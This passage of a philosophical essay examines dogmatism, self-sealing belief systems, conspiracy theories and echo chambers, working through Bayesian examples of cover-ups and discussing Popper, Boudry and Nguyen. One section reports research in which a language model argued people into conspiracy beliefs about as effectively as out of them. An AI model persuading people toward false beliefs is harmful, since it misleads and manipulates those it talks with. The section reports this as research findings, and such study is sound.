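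The coin example also illustrates a gap in Harman's reply, which is that some evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge. After the first ten heads, the woman may still know that the coin is fair, and she can reasonably conclude that the run was a fluke. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that this leaves a dilemma. Either the woman may disregard the run, which is dogmatic, or people must sometimes take into account evidence they know is misleading, which sounds bizarre.

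This sounds less bizarre when we consider the tosses that follow. If the woman dismisses the first run as a fluke, her odds go back to a million to one. The next ten heads will then also look like a fluke, and so will every ten after that. She was right to think the first run was probably misleading, but she still had to give it some weight.

A belief can therefore be sealed at any level of confidence. If a man starts at even odds and meets ten pieces of evidence for his belief and ten against, each with a likelihood ratio of two, he should end at even odds. But if he counts only the favorable pieces, he ends at 1,024 to one. The physicist Robert Millikan may have done something like this on a small scale when he used drops of liquid to measure the charge of the electron. He discounted some drops because their measurements were too far from the plausible range, and the remaining measurements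 agreed more closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rachel Fraser sees a vicious circle in this, though a defender can say that Millikan was responsibly removing bad data.

Ordinary updating also gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, because it only multiplies, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. A dogmatist's conclusion can depend entirely on that order. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, imagines someone with no opinion who consults two equally reliable authorities, one who supports a hypothesis and one who rejects it. If he believes the first one he meets and dismisses the other as misleading, his opinion may depend on which one he happens to visit first because their office is closer to his home.

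It can still be reasonable to reject an argument without refuting it. Zeno argued that nothing moves, and his contemporaries probably couldn't say where he had gone wrong. Kelly thinks they were still justified in concluding that he had. They were much surer that things move than that a clever argument with no visible flaw was sound. They could give his argument some weight and remain almost as sure that things move.

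### Peirce and the influence of other people

The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), described a simple way to keep a belief, which he called the method of tenacity. You choose an answer, repeat it to yourself, and learn to turn away from anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend's argument, which is very close to Kripke's, was that Peirce was no expert and might fall for the paper's fallacies. Since Peirce agreed that free trade was the true doctrine and didn't want to believe anything false, the friend concluded that he had better not read it.

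Peirce thinks the only aim of inquiry is to settle opinion, and that a firm belief satisfies us entirely, whether it is true or not. So he doesn't accuse the tenacious man of missing the truth. If a man manages to keep every disturbing thought out of view all his life, Peirce writes, "I do not see what can be said against his doing so." Someone who takes stability as the only test of a person's values is in much the same position.

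Peirce objects that the method won't work. The tenacious man will find that other people think differently, and "in some saner moment" it will occur to him that their opinions are as good as his. Then his confidence will fail. Peirce thinks the impulse behind this thought is too strong for people to suppress unless they become hermits.

The argument works only if the man meets people who disagree and treats their opinions as comparable to his own. A believer can avoid either. He can avoid disagreement on one subject without withdrawing from society, and Peirce's friend proposed skipping a newspaper to do so. Another believer might argue with opponents every day but regard them all as fools, so he never reaches the saner moment when he thinks their opinions are as good as his. A community can make this dismissal easier by teaching its members to distrust outsiders.

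Discounting other people's opinions is often reasonable. A doctor need not lose confidence in a diagnosis because the patient's uncle disagrees, since even before hearing his opinion she could have explained why hers was worth more. But if a believer's only reason for thinking that his opponents are fools is that they reject his belief, he is using the belief to dismiss objections to it.

So Peirce was probably right that contact with other people unsettles many who would like to keep their views. But someone whose values have survived fifty years among people who disagree may have learned from those people or may have ignored them, so the survival of those values doesn't show that they were ever reconsidered.

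### Unequal scrutiny

A person can also become entrenched without ignoring any evidence. Kelly discusses a 1979 experiment in which the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder. Each side became more confident of its original view instead of moving closer to the other. Participants examined the studies that contradicted their view more closely than those that supported it, and many of the faults they found were real.

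Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, who listens to Socrates argue that human beings have immortal souls. Suppose Cebes is convinced that they don't. He might conclude that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false, and think no more about it, which would be dogmatism in Kripke's sense. Or he might suspect a mistake, examine the argument closely, and discover that Socrates has used a word in two senses. He would not have looked so hard if he had liked the conclusion, but the double meaning would be just as good a reason to reject the argument for someone who believed in immortal souls.

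People also tend to look harder for alternative explanations when a fact counts against their view. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour without it. A supporter takes this as a sign of deterrence and looks no further. An opponent looks for another explanation and may find a good one, such as a difference in the age of the population. If she does, she is right to give the figures less weight than the supporter does, because how strongly a fact supports a theory depends partly on what else could explain it.

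Small differences of this kind add up. Suppose there are ten studies supporting a person's view and ten opposing it. Five on each side are worthless because of a hidden flaw, and each sound study has a likelihood ratio of two in favor of its side. If she checks all twenty, the sound studies cancel out and her odds stay the same. If she checks only the opposing studies, she discards five of them and keeps all ten supporting ones, so the odds she gives her view rise by a factor of 32, even though she has never rejected a sound study or invented a flaw.

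It is hard to say which step was unreasonable. Kelly points out that how long to spend on a piece of evidence is a practical question and may depend on whether one has a flight to catch. Scientists also spend more effort on results that don't fit their theories than on results that do, and science would probably go worse if they didn't. He concludes that someone unaware of this tendency can reasonably believe what her evidence supports, but that once she learns of it, she should become less confident of the beliefs that have probably benefited from it, especially long-held ones.

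This is a problem for the openness condition. The woman with the studies would have changed her mind if the hostile ones had been flawless, so she was open to good reasons and is not a dogmatist. Yet her confidence comes partly from where she started. The elder brother might be in the same position. He visited the nursing home to check his cousin's argument, but he may not have checked whether the paid carer would turn up every night.

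Kelly's correction is also hard to apply. Kelly recommends that people lower their confidence but doesn't say by how much, and a person can't easily work out which flaws she would have found in arguments she never examined. She could ask someone who disagrees with her to check those arguments.

### Evidence that someone could easily have had

It is hard to say what the younger brother has done wrong. If a person's evidence consists only of what he has taken in, an unopened letter is not part of it. The younger brother's belief may then fit his evidence perfectly *because* he refused to read the letter.

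Simion rejects this way of thinking in *Resistance to Evidence*. The nineteenth-century philosopher W. K. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. Simion argues that people also have a duty to believe what sufficient evidence supports, if the evidence is easily available and nothing else defeats it. On her account, evidence for a claim includes facts that a person is in a position to know and that make the claim more probable, whether or not the person pays attention to them.

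*Resistance to Evidence as Epistemic Malfunction*, a chapter of the same book, bases this duty on the function of our cognitive systems, which Simion takes to be producing knowledge. A system that resists available evidence is malfunctioning in how it takes things in, as lungs would be if they took in no oxygen from good air, even if they did everything else properly.

She also considers the idea that ignoring evidence is wrong because other people expect us to know certain things. She thinks this gives bad social norms too much influence. If the younger brother's family expected its members not to read letters from cousins, he would meet that expectation by leaving the letters in his drawer, but he would still be ignoring evidence.

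Under Simion's qualifications, it can sometimes be reasonable to stand firm, for instance when a tenth letter repeats the first nine or when a cousin is paid by nursing homes. "Easily available" is harder to define, because anyone with a library card can easily get more evidence than they could read in a lifetime. The term describes a letter in one's hand much better than it describes everything written about nursing homes.

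Kelly treats decisions about what to examine as practical ones, so he would probably give a different account of the younger brother's fault. The disagreement matters little for a test of stability, because both accounts direct attention to the evidence that a person failed to take in.

### From beliefs to values

Many values depend on beliefs about facts, and the analysis applies easily to these values. If a man supports the death penalty only because he thinks it deters murder, and he gives no weight to any study that suggests otherwise, his support is as dogmatic as his belief.

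People can also scrutinise arguments about values unequally, finding real flaws in arguments against their own values while leaving the arguments for them unexamined. Kelly admits that he can't remember a time when he was aware of the question of whether abortion or eating red meat is permissible but had no opinion on it. If most people are like this, they have been checking arguments unequally since childhood.

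Evidence against a basic value, such as valuing solitude for its own sake, is harder to identify. A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. A moral realist, who believes in independent truths about value, can apply this directly. An idealizing subjectivist could treat the value as a prediction that the person would still care about solitude after the right kind of reflection. Evidence against it might then be that similar people tend to lose interest in solitude once they think about it. But this prediction depends on which kind of reflection counts as right.

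Kripke's argument is also more dangerous when applied to values. Resolving to ignore all evidence about your car does not keep it in the car park. But if a woman resolves to ignore every argument against solitude, she may go on valuing it however long she reflects. If stability under reflection is the test of her real values, her resolution has made her right that solitude is one of them. The example of the airport guard doesn't help here, because the passenger was harmless whatever the guard decided.

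For values, then, "evidence against" has to mean something like a reason to give the value up or care about it less. The reason could be a fact about what the value leads to, a conflict with something else the person cares about, or a discovery about how she came to have it. There is no agreed way to quantify such reasons. Not everything that would change a person's values is such a reason, since an addictive drug could change them too. Good's result about free evidence doesn't help, because it assumes that a person judges the outcome by the same values before and after seeing the evidence.

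Firmness differs from dogmatism because how much a value counts in someone's decisions is separate from whether she would reconsider it. A pacifist who would refuse to fight under any circumstances is firm but not dogmatic if she reads the best defences of war she can find and would give up her pacifism if one of them convinced her. Another pacifist is less committed, and might well fight if soldiers came to his door, but he is dogmatic because he leaves the room whenever anybody defends war.

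## Belief systems that explain away counterevidence

A self-sealing belief system is a set of beliefs with built-in means of explaining away evidence and criticism directed at it. The dogmatic pacifist has to leave the room when somebody defends war, but someone with a self-sealing belief system can stay, think about every objection, and end up as sure as before, or surer. The younger brother would have the beginnings of such a system if he read his cousin's letter and concluded, on no evidence, that nursing homes were paying her. He would have the rest if he took her denial as a sign that they were paying her well.

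### Theories that fit everything

The philosopher Karl Popper was briefly a Marxist in 1919 and later volunteered in one of the psychologist Alfred Adler's clinics for children, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He noticed that followers of Marx, Freud and Adler found support for their theories everywhere. A Marxist, Popper (1957) recalled, could not open a newspaper without finding support on every page, both in the news and in its presentation, which revealed the paper's class bias. Each group could also explain why other people disagreed, by attributing it to their class interest or to repressions that nobody had yet analysed.

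Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. A Freudian can say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime while the other needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper couldn't think of any behaviour that would contradict either theory. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight by a definite amount, so astronomers' photographs of an eclipse could have shown that it was wrong.

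The followers were wrong to count every event that fit their theory as support for it. If a theory makes the murder and the rescue no more or less probable than they were anyway, the likelihood ratio is one in both cases, and neither event should change anyone's odds that the theory is true. So no event refutes or supports a theory that fits everything.

Popper used the phrase "reinforced dogmatism" for a doctrine whose defenders have made criticism harmless in advance. His main example was Hegel's dialectic, which treats contradictions as a normal stage in the progress of thought, so a critic who finds a contradiction in it has only found what Hegel's followers expected. Popper also complained that Marxist dialecticians dismissed their critics as people who didn't understand dialectic. Groisman (2007), in *What is Dialectic?*, replies that Popper was himself rather dogmatic in making this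 complaint about all Marxist dialecticians. The reply is fair, since some critics of dialectic presumably don't understand it, and someone who treats every defence as an evasion can also dismiss any counterargument.

### Added and built-in defences

In a chapter of *Here be Dragons* based on an article he wrote with Johan Braeckman, Boudry (2011) distinguishes two ways a belief system can become invulnerable. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside to protect the system. An epistemic defence mechanism has the same effect but is part of the system's own structure. Astrologers use an immunizing strategy when they write forecasts that would fit almost any week, because nothing in astrology requires them to write vaguely. Freud's treatment of his critics is a defence mechanism. If people do repress painful wishes, one would expect them to resist a theory that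 exposes those wishes, and to disguise their resistance as rational argument.

Boudry and Braeckman describe five types, which can take either form:

1. Moving targets. Freud held that all neuroses come from repressed libido, by which he meant something plainly sexual. To explain the neuroses of soldiers after the First World War, he stretched the word to cover a general kind of self-love.
2. Explanations after the event. A water diviner said that his powers obviously weren't working whenever he failed, so he left his failures out of his success rate.
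3. Conspiracy thinking. David Jacobs, a history professor who believes that aliens abduct people, explains the thin evidence by saying that the aliens cloud their victims' memories.
4. Changing the rules. Some alternative therapists say that each patient is radically unique, so there is no point in comparing a treated group with an untreated one.
5. Invisible escape clauses. Some parapsychologists believe that sceptics emit a negative psychic force, which would explain why experiments fail when sceptics are watching.

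It can be hard to say whether one of these defenses is a strategy or a mechanism. Many parapsychologists now hold that psychic powers are elusive by nature. If elusiveness is part of their theory, then the theory predicts failed experiments, and the defense is a mechanism. If someone added elusiveness as an excuse after the experiments failed, it's an immunizing strategy. Nobody has the authority to decide which version is the real theory, and an excuse repeated for long enough tends to become part of it.

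The distinction between immunizing strategies and defence mechanisms still matters for judging whether someone's values are stable for good reasons. An immunizing strategy is something a person does, so we can ask him to stop. But a person can inherit a defence mechanism with the rest of his beliefs and apply it in good faith. Boudry thinks believers often don't plan their evasions. So it isn't enough to require that people read everything and think about it sincerely.

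Requiring people to update their beliefs correctly may not be enough to keep them open to counterevidence. Asher and Hunter (2022), in *When learning becomes impossible*, analyse a learner who follows the ordinary rules of probability but gets her information from what other people say and write. Her background beliefs affect how she interprets this testimony, and her interpretation affects her background beliefs. They show that under fairly mild assumptions she can become unable to learn, even though she applies the rules of probability correctly.

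### Epistemic black holes

An undisturbed lawn is evidence against the belief that there is a badger in your garden, but it fits the belief that there is a spy there, because a good spy would leave no trace.

*On epistemic black holes* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2024) uses the term in its title for belief systems that posit intelligent agents who deliberately evade detection. Anyone who accepts such a system should expect to find no evidence for it, and perhaps some evidence against it. Conspiracy theories are the most obvious examples.

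People who plot in secret do try to hide it, so someone who believes in a plot has good reason to expect missing documents and false trails. In *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, Boudry (2022) therefore accepts that the usual complaint about excuses, that they are ad hoc and there is no reason to believe them except to save the theory, fails here. Boudry thinks this is why such beliefs are so hard to escape. When investigators exposed the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* as a forgery from tsarist Russia, many of its admirers decided that the exposure was itself a Jewish campaign against a leaked document.

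He also gives a recipe for producing a conspiracy theory about any event. The theorist calls the official account a cover story, collects its loose ends, which always exist, and finds somebody who gained from the event. The theorist then treats missing evidence as concealment, contrary evidence as forgery, and critics as accomplices or dupes. The recipe works even on events that really were conspiracies. According to one theory about Watergate, Nixon was innocent and his enemies staged the break-in and the cover-up to get rid of him.

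A method that can implicate anyone gives no reason to suspect anyone in particular. Self-ratifying procedures have a similar problem, since they can be used to justify any values. But Boudry overstates the point when he goes from saying that the evidence is compatible with many rival plots to saying that it supports them equally. The Mafia and the Boy Scouts could each have arranged a shooting and hidden their tracks, but we would still suspect the Mafia first, because it is much easier to believe that they would and could do it.

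Boudry's main argument against black holes depends on how hard it is to hide things. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that events usually leave far more traces than anyone needs to work out what happened. A murderer has to remove every footprint, fingerprint and particle of skin separately. A plot involves several people over weeks or months, so it leaves more traces. Al-Qaeda tried to hide its preparations for the attacks of 11 September 2001, but by that evening the director of the CIA could tell the president who was responsible. A popular rival theory is that someone brought the Twin Towers down with explosives. This would have taken weeks of work inside two occupied office buildings, but no employee noticed it and no participant has confessed.

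A lack of evidence for a plot means little early in an investigation, when nobody has looked, but it means more later. A believer can then say that the investigators were part of the plot, but this makes the plot bigger, and a bigger plot should have left more traces. If nobody finds those either, the believer has to add still more people. On this view, someone who began by suspecting that Lee Harvey Oswald had an accomplice may eventually have to suspect the official commission that investigated Kennedy's death, and then whoever failed to expose the commission.

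We only know about the plots that failed, so there could be thousands that were never discovered. That possibility should make us less sure how many secrets there are, but it doesn't help anyone work out what they are.

### Every theory can be rescued

It is sometimes reasonable to explain away counterevidence. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted, they didn't give up the theory. Some of them supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course and worked out where it would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Mercury also moved in a way that Newton's theory didn't predict, and astronomers tried the same explanation. They named the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

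Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine concluded from the logic of such cases that a theory makes predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, for example that there are no other planets nearby and that the telescope works. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. So people can always keep the theory by giving up an auxiliary assumption, and sometimes they should.

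Imre Lakatos accepted this and looked for a way to tell good rescues from bad ones. He described a research programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. Scientists may change the belt freely, but if the changes only protect the core and never lead to new discoveries, the programme is degenerating. The unseen planet was a good rescue because astronomers could use it to work out where to point their telescopes. This test seems right as far as it goes, but the Vulcan hypothesis also gave astronomers a place to look, and, as the philosopher Lee Basham has objected, Lakatos gives no usable standard for when a programme has degenerated so far that one ought to abandon it.

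Scientists rarely refute their own favourite hypotheses, as Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci (2014) acknowledge in *What makes weird beliefs thrive?*, but their rivals are happy to try. A field can therefore correct itself even when few of its members would correct themselves. A person who reflects alone on her values has no such rivals unless she finds some.

Real conspirators also hide evidence. Brian Keeley, who started the modern philosophical discussion of conspiracy theories in 1999, observed that investigators might never have uncovered Watergate or the Iran-Contra affair if they had strictly refused to consider unfalsifiable hypotheses. Boudry agrees that it was unreasonable to dismiss the theories about these scandals at the start. Other true stories would have sounded like typical conspiracy theories at the time. The FBI secretly disrupted domestic political groups under COINTELPRO,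 the CIA drugged people without their knowledge in MK-Ultra, and government doctors in Tuskegee left black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease.

Believers often also have separate evidence for a cover-up. In the Kennedy case, the doctor who led the autopsy burned his original notes, and an FBI agent destroyed a note from Oswald on a superior's orders. These acts are some evidence, but probably not much, because officials who had merely been careless with a future assassin would also want to destroy the proof.

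### What a cover-up costs

Suppose a newspaper alleges that some ministers rigged a large contract. You think there is a 0.3 chance that they did and, if so, a 0.2 chance that they could ensure that any official inquiry found nothing. An inquiry then reports finding nothing. This result was certain if the ministers rigged the contract and covered it up, and had a 0.1 chance if they rigged it without a cover-up. If they didn't rig it, the chance was 0.95, because inquiries occasionally find something suspicious by mistake.

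| Possibility | Before the inquiry | Chance of finding nothing | The two multiplied | After the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot with cover-up | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Plot without cover-up | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.03 |
| No plot | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.89 |

The numbers in the last column come from dividing each product by their sum, which is 0.749. The probability of a plot has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.11. But if there was a plot, it is now much more likely that there was a cover-up:

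P(cover-up | plot, nothing found) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.024) ≈ 0.71

So it is correct to say, after the report, "If they did it, they must have covered it up." It is a mistake to say this and go on thinking that a plot is as likely as before. A man who makes this mistake treats the whole 0.3 as if it had always been a plot with a cover-up:

P(plot | nothing found) = 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.31

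When an inquiry finds no evidence of a plot, someone who believes in the plot may conclude that the plotters controlled the inquiry. Before the inquiry, he would have agreed that most plotters couldn't do that, so the finding should greatly weaken his belief in the plot. He can reasonably think a cover-up is more likely than he did before, but he is wrong to do so without giving up most of his belief in the plot.

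The gap widens with more inquiries. Suppose a foreign inquiry follows, and ministers who corrupted the first have a 0.2 chance of corrupting this one. It also finds nothing. Your probability for the plot drops to about 0.03, because the plot would now require two cover-ups. The man who assumes that guilty ministers would corrupt every inquiry goes up to 0.32. After twenty inquiries that all find nothing, he is at 0.54 and thinks the ministers are probably guilty. He believes each inquiry had a small chance of finding something suspicious if the ministers were innocent and no chance if they were guilty, so he counts every clean report as slight evidence of guilt.

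Someone whose probability of a plot stays near 0.3 after one inquiry need not have made a mistake. Suppose the ministers appoint the judges, own the newspapers and have jailed the last three people who investigated them. Then the chance of a cover-up, given a plot, might be 0.9 from the start, and an inquiry that finds nothing lowers the probability of a plot only from 0.30 to 0.29. Boudry makes the same point when he writes that missing evidence is more informative in open societies than in authoritarian ones. The person in the dictatorship and the man who simply assumes a cover-up hold almost the same opinion as each other, both before and after the report. We can tell them apart only by knowing whether they had reasons to expect a cover-up other than the failure to find a plot.

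### Three meanings of "self-sealing"

Philosophers who think that each conspiracy theory deserves judgment on its own merits call themselves particularists. Hagen, in *Conspiracy Theories and the Failure of Intellectual Critique*, is a book-length defence of this position. Their opponents, the generalists, think such theories share a defect that justifies suspicion in advance, and often say that the defect is being self-sealing. Particularists can reply that the word has at least three meanings:

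1. People who hold the theory resist counterevidence to some degree.
2. People who hold the theory refuse to give way to any counterevidence at all.
3. People could, in principle, defend the theory against any counterevidence.

Nearly everyone resists evidence against their beliefs, and doing so is often reasonable. Any theory can also be defended indefinitely, as Duhem and Quine pointed out. Refusing to accept any counterevidence is a serious fault, but one has to look at what believers do to show that they are guilty of it. It's easy to assume that because a conspiracy theorist could always blame the conspirators for counterevidence, he always will.

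In *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, Napolitano accepts that someone who believes in a conspiracy may reasonably resist some counterevidence. But she proposes to call the belief a conspiracy theory only if the person would dismiss all counterevidence as the conspirators' work. Under this definition, two people could believe the same story about the moon landing and only one of them would hold a conspiracy theory.

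Particularists raise several objections to Napolitano's definition. She appeals to the frustration of arguing with conspiracy theorists, but conspiracy theorists are just as frustrated with people who trust institutions that have lied before. Many beliefs ordinarily called conspiracy theories wouldn't meet her definition, because some of the people who hold them do change their minds. People can also hold an official account in the same sealed way, so the fault seems to lie with certain people and not with a class of theories. This last objection is a problem for defining "conspiracy theory", but it is more of an advantage for testing whether values are stable, since such a test should detect how a person holds a view, whatever the view is.

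Boudry thinks the fault lies in the theories. He would reject any that can survive only if the conspirators are preternaturally clever and powerful, and he thinks nearly all popular conspiracy theories are like this. Particularists reply that "preternaturally" has to mean something quite strong. A billionaire has more influence and better information than most of us, and nobody should dismiss a suspicion about him for assuming that. If the word means superhuman, assuming such conspirators does justify dismissing a theory, but many unofficial theories don't assume them.

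It can be hard to say how many people a theory needs. The physicist David Grimes estimated that hiding the supposed dangers of vaccines would take tens of thousands of conspirators, a figure he reached by counting everyone who worked for the major drug companies. Andrew Wakefield, who lost his medical licence after his discredited work linking a vaccine to autism, answered that in the case he had in mind it took five. Both figures are self-serving. A false result could start with five people, but others would have to defend it afterwards, and some of those might honestly believe it. (There is ample evidence against Wakefield's claim about vaccines that has nothing to do with counting conspirators.)

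Some generalists defend a weaker claim. As *Is there anything wrong with "conspiracy theories"?* (2023) notes, one can be suspicious only of theories with some further flaw, such as being self-insulated, without having to reject the truth about Watergate. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them, and argues that particularists can't accept even this. A presumption against a theory is a low starting probability, so it still matters after somebody offers evidence for the theory, although particularists tend to reply that it doesn't. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten in favour of a plot raises a starting probability of 0.3 to about 0.81, but raises one of 0.03 only to about 0.24. Particularists are right, though, that nobody can skip the evidence and that the starting probability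 itself needs a defence.

### How sealed believers are

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether conspiracy theorists would respond to better counterevidence. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. Each person then had a three-round conversation with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. For some participants, the researchers told the model to answer the evidence that person had given and argue against the theory. The control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

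Conversations arguing against the theories reduced people's confidence in them by about 20% on average, so a person who started at 80 out of 100 would typically end up in the mid-sixties. The effect was just as large two months later, and it also appeared among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Just the facts* (2025), varied the model's instructions to find out why the conversations worked. The effect disappeared when the model had to persuade people without factual counterevidence.

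These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that conspiracy theorists generally dismiss whatever anyone tells them. Many had perhaps never met anyone who knew the details of their theory and was patient enough to go through them. But most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards, and the average may hide some whose belief didn't change at all. The sample also included only people willing to describe their beliefs to researchers, and the most suspicious might refuse.

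Someone who revises a belief slightly may also be making a milder form of the mistake about cover-ups. Suppose that after the inquiry into the contract, a woman decides that the chance of a cover-up, given a plot, must have been 0.6 all along, though she has no separate reason to think so. Her probability for the plot falls from 0.3 to 0.22, when it should have fallen to 0.11. She has responded too little to the evidence, but an experimenter who measured her belief before and after would record a success.

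In a later study, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other colleagues told a model to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model increased belief about as well as it reduced it. So a person who changes her mind in conversation may just be easy to persuade, rather than responsive to good reasons. Encouragingly, the model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. An openness condition should require not just that a person's values could change, but that good arguments would change them more easily than bad ones.

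The most famous evidence that believers explain away counterevidence comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The researchers and their assistants joined the group, posing as believers. According to their book, when no flood came, the believers decided that their faith had saved the world, and began to seek publicity and converts, which they had previously avoided. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance. He argued that the failure clashed painfully with what the believers had given up for the prophecy, and that they could relieve the discomfort by persuading others that it was true.

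In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly (not the philosopher who writes about belief polarization) used newly opened papers from Festinger's archive to argue that this account is false and that the researchers knew it. The papers show that the group was already looking for converts before the date. Afterwards Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The researchers also interfered a great deal. They made up psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had helped bring about the story's climactic events. If Kelly is right, the classic example of a belief surviving refutation is closer to an example of people giving up a belief when it failed.

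A religious movement can survive failed prophecies by reinterpreting them. The Jehovah's Witnesses trace their origins to people who expected Christ to return in 1873 or 1874. When nobody saw him, they concluded that he had come on time but was invisible. Boudry cites a historical study by Joseph Zygmunt, who found that the movement repeatedly reinterpreted failed predictions in this way, always so that no observation could count against the new version. It now has millions of members. Groups that find a good explanation for their failed predictions may last while those that don't disappear, so the surviving belief systems may be more resistant to counterevidence than most of the people who have ever held one.

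### Doubt as temptation

The contract, the flood and the moon landing are all matters of fact, so evidence can eventually show a believer to be wrong. Suppose instead that a religious community forbids its members to speak to anyone who leaves, and teaches that any doubt about the rule is a temptation from the devil. Daniel, whose sister has left, misses her and begins to think that the rule is cruel, but the elders tell him that this is exactly what temptation feels like.

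Political doctrines can work the same way. Some Marxists have treated objections from outside as expressions of bourgeois class consciousness. They can also say that a worker who is content with his position suffers from false consciousness, meaning he has absorbed ideas that serve the people who exploit him. They can then interpret any anger he develops as an awakening and his continued contentment as evidence of how deeply he has been deceived.

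Such diagnoses are sometimes correct. A recovering alcoholic who thinks one glass would do no harm should be suspicious of the thought, and someone who learned as a child to expect very little may be content with too little. As with the cover-up, the hypothesis is legitimate, but using it to protect a belief should make that belief somewhat less credible.

Temptation explains some doubts better than others. If Daniel began to doubt the rule against drinking just before a party, temptation would be an excellent explanation. It is a weaker explanation for his doubt about the rule against speaking to his sister, because acting on that doubt will lose him his job and all his friends, and he will gain only the chance to drive her to hospital twice a week. To keep calling this doubt a temptation, the elders have to believe in a subtler devil who tempts people through their kindness. Conspiracy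 believers make a similar adjustment when they assume the plotters are cleverer each time an inquiry finds nothing.

Daniel has no equivalent of an inquiry, at least if idealizing subjectivism is true. He is in the same position as the woman who resolved to ignore every argument against solitude. If he dismisses each doubt as the elders taught him to, the rule will survive his reflection, and a test based only on stability will count the elders as right.

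Daniel could ask them what kind of doubt they would take seriously. They might listen to one that had lasted for years, or one that came from somebody with nothing to gain. If they say that the devil can imitate any doubt, he has learned that they would say the same thing if the rule were cruel.

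## Echo chambers and the control of trust

Daniel's elders have forbidden him to speak to his sister, who left the community. If they had done nothing else, one phone call might change his mind, since he would have no reason to doubt her. But if they had also taught him that people who leave become liars, he could talk to her every evening and still give no weight to anything she said.

### Bubbles and chambers

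In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen argues that people often confuse these two ways of cutting someone off. An epistemic bubble is a social network from which relevant voices are missing, which can happen without anyone intending it. People choose friends they like, who tend to resemble them, and then get their news from those friends. Nguyen imagines a network made up only of professors of aesthetics. These intelligent, reliable people would keep him up to date on opera and ballet, but he might not hear that his country was sliding into fascism.

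A bubble can also make people too confident. Wittgenstein gives the example of someone who looks through several copies of the same newspaper and treats each one as further support for the headline. A woman makes a similar mistake if she picks her friends because they like her diet, and then finds it reassuring that they all like it. Each friend may have reached that opinion independently, but she guaranteed their agreement by how she chose them.

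An echo chamber is a social structure whose members hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines it as a group whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders and must accept certain core beliefs to belong, including some that justify this difference in trust. His main example comes from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh attacked opposing views, but he also gave his listeners reasons to distrust anyone who held them. According to Jamieson and Cappella, his listeners' beliefs could survive frequent contact with the other side.

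New information breaks a bubble because the people inside have no reason to reject it. Members of an echo chamber do reject it, because information nearly always comes from other people, and they already distrust the people who supply it. Few of us have checked for ourselves that the climate is warming. We trust journalists, who trust scientists, who trust other scientists and the people who wrote their software. Someone who distrusts everyone in this chain can dismiss even an excellent graph as a fabrication.

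So we help someone in a bubble by enlarging E, the set of inputs to her reflection. Someone in an echo chamber may already have in E the arguments a bubble would leave out, but she gives them no weight.

### Predicting the objection

Nguyen describes a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group. The leader says the ghosts hate the group for knowing about them, so outsiders will deny that the ghosts exist and call the followers lunatics. The followers then meet outsiders who do both. Nguyen calls this a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. The followers stop counting the denial as evidence against the leader's teaching, and they give the leader credit for predicting it.

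Suppose a follower gives the creed a probability of 0.7 and thinks outsiders are four times as likely to deny it if it is false as if it is true. A denial divides her odds by four, so her probability falls to about 0.37. If she instead believes that outsiders will deny the creed whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is one, and her probability stays at 0.7 however many of them deny it.

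Now consider her trust in the leader. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.7 to his being reliable, and thinks the denial had a 0.95 chance of happening if he is reliable and a 0.6 chance if he isn't. When she hears the denial, her trust goes up:

P(reliable | denial) = 0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.79

An outsider who argues with her therefore makes her trust the leader more. If she believes in the ghosts mainly because the leader says they exist, she may well become more confident that they do.

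The 0.6 is hard to defend, though. If the leader is unreliable and there are no ghosts, we would expect outsiders to say so nearly every time. With 0.95 in place of 0.6, her trust stays at 0.7. She is impressed only because she hasn't noticed that a fraud could safely have made the same prediction. A clever leader can make this harder to notice by adding details. If he says that her brother will cry, offer her money and mention their dead mother, and her brother does, the leader has shown some real knowledge, but only of how worried relatives behave, which has little to do with ghosts.

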